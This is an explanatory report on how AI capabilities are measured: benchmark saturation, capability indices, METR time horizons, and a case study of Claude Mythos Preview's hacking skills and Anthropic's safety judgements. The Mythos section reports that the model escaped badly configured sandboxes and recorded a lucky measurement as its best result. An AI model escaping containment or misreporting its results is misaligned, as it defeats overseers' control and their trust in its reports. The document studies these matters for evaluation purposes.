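*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks across 947 language and vision tasks. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. For those with a longer history, the team sorted 1,079 curves of record results over time by shape. In 460 the record grew fairly steadily, in 378 it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply.

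A flat curve can mean that models had reached a benchmark's ceiling, but Ott and colleagues point out that a record can also stall because methods stop improving or researchers lose interest. The shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation applies.

Akhtar and Reuel examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. They considered a benchmark saturated when the gap between the best and fifth-best models was small relative to the uncertainty in their scores. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. Keeping the answers private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

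The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and Reuel calculated uncertainty. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items, so they treated a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. On such a test, scores of 92% and 90% for the best and fifth-best models would count as high saturation, though the gap would be about five standard errors if all 10,000 items were counted. When they used the full number of items instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated barely changed, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their count.

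Hard new tests have filled up quickly too. By September 2026 even FrontierMath and, with suitable software, ARC-AGI-3 were nearly full.

Akhtar and Reuel point out that saturation can be good news about a model. If models pass nearly all of a valid test, they have probably mastered what it measures. For a test of dangerous capabilities, this is a clear finding, and the test can no longer support a rule-out claim. An evaluator who still wants to claim that the model falls short of some higher level of danger needs other evidence.

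By November 2025, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous AI research were saturated, so the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 relied on a survey of employees. The model would count as below the threshold if a majority thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it sped up work by less than a factor of three. A quarter of the employees could have said that it could replace a junior colleague without changing the verdict. Most of the hacking tests were saturated too, and the card set no threshold for them. On biological weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on a text-based trial of how much the model helped people, and the result was very close to the threshold. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the hacking benchmark Cybench, so the benchmark can't measure any later improvement.

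### What the pursuit of records adds

All-or-nothing marking and saturated benchmarks can hide gains even without published rankings, but reporting only records makes both problems worse. Suppose a specialist system holds the record by completing 60% of the ten-step tasks. A general model improves its success rate per step from 0.50 to 0.80, which raises its score from 0.1% to 11%. The rankings don't show this improvement because the model is still far behind the specialist. If the next version reaches 0.96 per step, it scores 66% and takes the record, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. Ott and colleagues' curves also track only the best result so far, so some of the 241 late bursts may have followed years of progress by systems that were behind the leader.

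Near the ceiling, a new record is at most a point or two above the old one, and a results table doesn't show that the failure rate may have halved. A point gained by chance can also look like progress in the same table. Reporting failure rates with their margins of error would help with both problems, as would an index that places easy and hard tests on one scale.

Researchers who want to set records have a reason to build harder tests once a benchmark stops showing gains, as they did with SuperGLUE after GLUE. Safety evaluators have less of this pressure because they work with thresholds, but a threshold can hide progress just as well. If the threshold is 50% on the ten-step tasks, a model with a 0.80 success rate per step completes 11% of them and passes the safety test comfortably, while a successor at 0.95 completes about 60% and crosses the threshold.

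## Measuring general capability across many benchmarks

A capability index is a single number that measures a model's general capability, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. A model that comes second on every benchmark holds no record but has a high index. The index is useful only if models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others.

### How closely scores move together

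In public results, models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's methods note swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake.) A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test.

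Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores each. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average.

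The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, and the others looked like noise. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scores were all from versions of Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

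Many models had never taken some of the tests, and Epoch AI filled these gaps with estimates from similar models. That probably made the scores look more orderly than they are. Other researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses. One found a single general factor, and the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Psychologists spent decades collecting tests that cover most of human intelligence before they could trust this kind of analysis. Nobody has done the same for AI, which may need different tests.

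A common factor also isn't the same as breadth. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. In the earlier example of ten specialists and a generalist, scores on any two tasks have a correlation of −0.11 among the specialists alone, because a specialist that is good at one task is bad at the other. Adding the generalist raises the correlation to 0.30, though no specialist has changed. A correlation describes a whole collection of models, so it can't show how broad any one of them is.

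### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index comes from a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare models that had taken different tests. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m,b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The function σ keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

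Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted every capability, difficulty and slope together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, so they fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

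The method can use a third model, R, to compare two models, P and Q, that have no benchmark in common, because R was evaluated on both P's benchmark and Q's.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | not tested |
| Model Q | not tested | 50% |
| Model R | 88% | 27% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and X has a difficulty of 0. For a score s, the formula then gives

C_m = D_b + ln[s / (1 − s)]

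P's score of 73% on X gives it a capability of about 1, and R's 88% gives it about 2. R scored 27% on Y, which puts it one unit below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty is 3. Q scored 50% on Y, so its capability is also 3. Q is two units ahead of P, although its published score is 23 points lower. On these estimates, P would score about 12% on Y and Q about 95% on X.

The comparison between P and Q depends on R's scores, which link X and Y. Suppose R had trained on some of X's answers and would have scored 73% on X without them. With that score, R's capability would be 1, Y's difficulty 2 and Q's capability 2, so Q's lead over P would be half as large, even though P's and Q's own scores were unchanged. Real data contain many such links, so an error in one matters less, and Epoch AI includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

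The scale has no maximum, because a capability can be any number and a harder benchmark can always have a higher difficulty. But estimating a model's capability requires at least one test that the model finds hard, because scores near a benchmark's ceiling give less information. With a slope of 1, scores of 98.2% and 99.3% can be a whole unit of capability apart, so a few faulty questions can badly distort the estimate. A model with perfect scores on every benchmark would have no finite best estimate. Ho and colleagues have the reverse problem with new, very hard benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

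The earlier ten-task example also shows why a specialist can get a low index. Suppose the ten tasks are equally difficult benchmarks with the same slope. The generalist's best-fitting capability correctly predicts 80% on each of them. A specialist that scores 90% on one task and 20% on the others gets a capability that predicts 27% on every task, which is 63 points too low for its best one. The low index is reasonable as a measure of general capability, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know about that one task.

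The formula's errors on real data are moderate. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves interpreting images.

GPT-5, which many people found disappointing in August 2025, was only slightly behind the usual pace of progress on the index. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5's lead over o3 was worth about three months of progress, and OpenAI had released o3 a little under four months earlier. GPT-5 was also more than a full unit ahead of GPT-4, the last model whose name had marked a new generation. Part of GPT-4's reputation may also come from how long it went unbeaten. It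 led the index for about a year, while no later model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A long series of comparable numbers can also show whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Their method isn't reliable enough to settle the matter, because it detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in several measures, around the time that models that reason before answering appeared. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because it is harder to train models on them.

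### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time, which is easier to understand than an index score such as 150. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task about six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's success from the human time. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance of success, the curve is

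ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − b log₂ t

The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, which is 2^(a/b). An agent with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 13 minutes, so it matters a great deal which one someone quotes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

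METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised its estimates (METR, 2026). The estimate for GPT-5 rose from about 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, while the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 minutes. By the new estimates, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days by the old ones. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore came from changing the tasks, although METR thinks the new set is better.

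Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and reports that it had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data can't show where its limit is. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

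This quickly affected safety testing. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests and depended mainly on Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A steady trend is evidence of what a new model can do, but it can't rule out that the model departs from the trend.

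On 20 November, METR published results on a new set of much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

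The capability index, which averages over many tests, would have predicted something close to this. Ho and colleagues converted capability into a time horizon, in minutes, with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). Starting from GPT-5 and adding 0.55 a year gives about 27 hours for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use, which is somewhat low but of the right order. In their own check, they fitted such a formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the others, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks predicted the time horizon less well, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. However, the time horizon was also measured mostly on software tasks.

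### Whether the hours mean what they seem to

A tenfold increase in the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

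This weakens the evidence for the most dramatic growth in the record. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so most of that increase was in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. The later growth, from one hour to many, was in a range where longer tasks were harder.

The human times are another weak point. METR used only the times of people who finished a task, and for 29% of its tasks it used an expert's figure instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could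 make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The speed of the trend is therefore more reliable than the number of hours. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result, and METR compares the agent with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The November update added a few tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR to use in its research. According to Faisal, METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

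The investor Ramez Naam thinks the horizon estimates in hours are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their employees gave to AI. According to Faisal, Naam estimated horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the horizons extrapolated from the capability index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

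Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The size is less certain, because employees' requests sometimes rest on a wrong assumption or leave out something essential. If such flaws make more than a fifth of requests at every length impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate. Safety evaluators should also be careful about taking comfort from Naam's figures, which show how much routine work people can hand over without checking. An attacker who can try again and see whether an attack worked needs much less reliability than that.

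### Rating items by the abilities they need

Both measures reduce a model to one number. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed "general scales" that keep abilities separate. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how heavily a test item draws on various kinds of reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. A language model applied the rubrics to items from 63 tasks. The team then used the results of 15 models to work out how demanding an item each model could handle on each scale.

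This is close to what Burden wanted when he described a maze-solver by the largest maze it could solve. If an item needs a lot of reasoning and a moderate knowledge of chemistry, a model that reasons well but knows little chemistry will probably fail it, and the ratings, unlike an average score, show why.

Zhou's team used the ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular item right. Their predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that weren't used to fit the predictor. This is useful to evaluators, who often need to predict results on tasks they can't safely or cheaply run. But someone has to write a task down before it can be rated, so the method can't cover a plan that no tester has thought of. The results also come from 15 language models, and they don't show how well the method would work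 for agents on attacks that last for days.

### One ability, or many that developers train together

Scores may move together because newer models are larger and have more training data of every kind. A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two skills each improve by one point a year. Among models from the same year, each skill varies around its average with a variance of 1, and the two have nothing to do with each other. If we pool models from five consecutive years, the yearly averages add a variance of 2 to each skill, so the correlation between them is

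2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

Epoch AI found almost exactly the same figure for benchmarks in different categories. It notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a better test, but few benchmarks have enough results for that.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

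The history of AI offers examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they soon outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also suggests the contingent world, though that training might improve other skills too.

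Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting next year's scores on familiar benchmarks, as long as developers keep working on everything, but it matters much more for dangerous abilities. In the deep world, a model can become good at planning a cyberattack without being trained to, so a rising index is a warning even if no one has tested for that ability. In the contingent world, abilities that developers neglect should lag behind, so the index would overstate them. But the contingent world isn't necessarily safe, because developers work very hard on programming, and hacking draws on the same ability, as Burden argued.

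Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. People also tend to notice new benchmarks when leading models do badly on them, which would make the common factor look weaker than it is.

### Biased benchmarks and hidden strengths

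An index can't correct faults that most of its benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that results depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing budget. The index will be too low if testers use models poorly on most of the benchmarks, and too high if developers tune their models for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this tuning more than others. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

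Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of developers publishing only their best results. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, users can also refit the index to benchmarks they trust, as Anthropic does with a version that relies mostly on internal tests. Refitting can correct a poor selection of tests, but it doesn't help with abilities that no benchmark covers.

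For safety evaluators, the more serious worry is a model that is unremarkable overall but very good at one dangerous thing. Suppose an index uses 38 benchmarks, all with a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on each. Its developer then gives it extra training in hacking, and its score on the one hacking benchmark rises to 95%. The model's average score rises only to 51.2%, and its estimated capability rises by 0.05, or about one month of ordinary progress. An evaluator who followed only the index would see nothing unusual.

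Anyone who used the same data to compare the hacking score with the score the index predicts would see the change, since the two differ by about 44 points. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The cybersecurity index also includes tests that the general index does not. A large gap between a model's cybersecurity index and its general index would be a good reason for an evaluator to look more closely.

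Epoch AI calculates a separate index for a field only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks, because results outside that range are too noisy. A model that scores 99% on every hacking test could therefore have no cybersecurity index until someone builds harder tests.

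## Claude Mythos Preview: a hacking ability that came from general improvement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them, and Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this. If that is right, the dangerous ability came from making the model better at ordinary work. The case also shows how well existing hacking tests could measure the change.

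### The release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that the first warning came during training, when early signs pointed to a model with very strong general abilities. So for the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

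Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks from its models, did not require it to hold the model back. The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic's next system card still left hacking off its list of risk dimensions. "Withheld" may be slightly too strong a word. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

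### Where the ability came from

In the technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own testers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) write that the model's hacking skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model much better at fixing flaws.

One of the model's discoveries makes this plausible. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw in how it handled acknowledgements, the messages that confirm which data has arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was valid but didn't check the start, which was usually harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the same number was both below one limit and above a higher one. Mythos Preview found that a start value about two billion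 away from the real one would overflow the system's arithmetic and pass both checks. A programmer repairing OpenBSD would need the same careful reading and reasoning.

The model also needed little expert help. Carlini and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. They assigned each copy of the model a different file and had another copy check the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. By contrast, two security experts had to build special tools for Naptime in 2024.

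The claim about training is still hard to check, because outsiders can't inspect the data and "not explicitly trained" could still allow a great deal of training on finding and fixing bugs. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes a comment in which Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic had tuned the model "to particular things" and that it wasn't even better at biology than its predecessor. But Carlini and colleagues attribute the hacking skill to coding, reasoning and autonomy, and a model can improve at those without improving at biology. Marcus's objection is evidence against a single underlying ability that improves everything equally, but not against the more worrying possibility that ordinary training in programming also produces strong hacking skills.

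### What the old and new tests showed

Anthropic had relied on hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview could solve nearly all of them. On Cybench, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges ten times each, and the model solved every one every time. It could still improve a little on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in real software from rough descriptions, across 1,507 tasks. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best Claude model. From that solid gain alone, an evaluator would have had little reason to think the model was too dangerous to release.

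The Firefox 147 test was much more revealing. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, sorted into 50 groups, and allowed it five attempts per group to build a program that could read and copy a secret. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. In the original experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated it as a benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, which would be 72% of the 250 attempts.

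Nearly all of those successes used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits weren't 181 separate discoveries. Anthropic therefore removed the crashes from those two flaws and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the removal than before, so a tester who ran only the first version would have underrated it. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognised the two best flaws, failed to exploit them and neglected the others.

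Anthropic also had an internal test that graded partial success. It ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and rated the worst crash on five levels, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. AISI counted completed steps as well as complete attacks in The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step network attack, and found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps.

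| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Crashes giving complete control | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On the measures that give partial credit, Mythos Preview scored between 1.2 and about 2.4 times as high as Opus 4.6. On those that require a complete attack, Opus 4.6 was at or near zero and Mythos Preview succeeded repeatedly, as expected with all-or-nothing scoring. Opus 4.6 already completed half of the network attack on average, so there was some warning in the number of steps completed but not in the number of complete attacks.

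### AISI's results

AISI also has a set of hacking puzzles at several levels of difficulty. No model could solve the expert level before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved it 73% of the time.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from further along in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the first version. That difference could be due to chance, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the computers that run industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed Cooling Tower, but AISI pointed out that it got stuck on the ordinary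 office-network part, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

These simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because nobody defends them and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic reports that, in outside testing, the model could escape from badly configured sandboxes, which are closed-off test computers, but found no new way out of one with proper settings and up-to-date software.

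AISI usually measures progress by the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview exceeded the range of this measure too, even with a deliberately low token limit. It solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so AISI could tell that it was far above the earlier trend but not how far.

### The bend in Anthropic's capability index

In Section 2.3.6 of the system card, Anthropic examines whether its models had started to improve faster in general. To do this, it built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The two datasets overlap only slightly, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ones.

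Anthropic kept only those of its models that had set a new high on the index. It then fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and computed

slope ratio = late slope ÷ early slope

Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the figures were 15.7 and 67.4.

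The higher ratio depends on only one new data point after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. If Anthropic had announced the same model after four months, the late slope would have been roughly half as steep. The lower ratio uses more data but still depends heavily on the latest model.

Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got large error bars. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

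Mythos Preview's jump may have been a one-off gain rather than a lasting change of pace. It was 5.8 points above the old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was about one point above it. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, those leads equal about five months and one month of progress, respectively.

### How Anthropic decided that AI had not caused the bend

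Anthropic measured the slope because it worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Its policy sets a threshold at AI causing roughly two years of progress in one year. It reasons that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because AI could speed up research while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down. Progress did accelerate with Mythos Preview, so the question was what had caused it.

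Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that the cause wasn't AI. The most direct is that it interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that AI hadn't helped them significantly. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because it considers the research details sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so Mythos Preview could not have contributed to it, though earlier models may have.

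A third argument concerns productivity. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic estimates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thinks that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times as large. Suppose that overall progress grows as a fixed power e of researchers' productivity u:

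progress multiplier = uᵉ

If doubling the pace takes an uplift of u = 40, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only about 30%. If e were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double the pace and meet the threshold. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of e, which the survey can't supply.

Staff made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan specified by a person. Anthropic concedes that it investigated only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

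The survey behind the fourfold figure is weak evidence. It was an informal Slack poll of 130 volunteers, who picked from preset answers. They also had to compare their work with working without AI, which few of them had done recently. METR's 2025 trial showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

A separate survey asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Two or three changed answers would noticeably alter the results, and all 18 respondents were judging their own employer's model.

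Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated research, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It says its main reason was its daily experience of the model, which didn't seem close to replacing senior researchers, rather than either survey. In one example, the model was asked to make a program faster. It ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as its new best. Such failures are informative, though Anthropic picked them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached. The model had passed nearly every threshold on Anthropic's formal research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out.

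### The sceptics' case

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within about two months, matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that release caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of hacking capability that mostly measures how well models exploit flaws.

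On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). The sceptics had a fair point, but much of the evidence for parity came from comparisons that couldn't show a difference. Some used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. AISI's results illustrate both problems. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Under the low token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time.

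Epoch AI's figure is also consistent with Anthropic's account that the hacking ability came from general improvement. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general index and about seven months ahead on the hacking index. The comparison is rough because the two trends cover different models and tests, but five months is well within Epoch AI's interval. We can therefore explain these numbers without assuming that hacking improved much more than everything else.

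The sceptics have a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that wasn't already saturated, so it looked at real discoveries. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic and its partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

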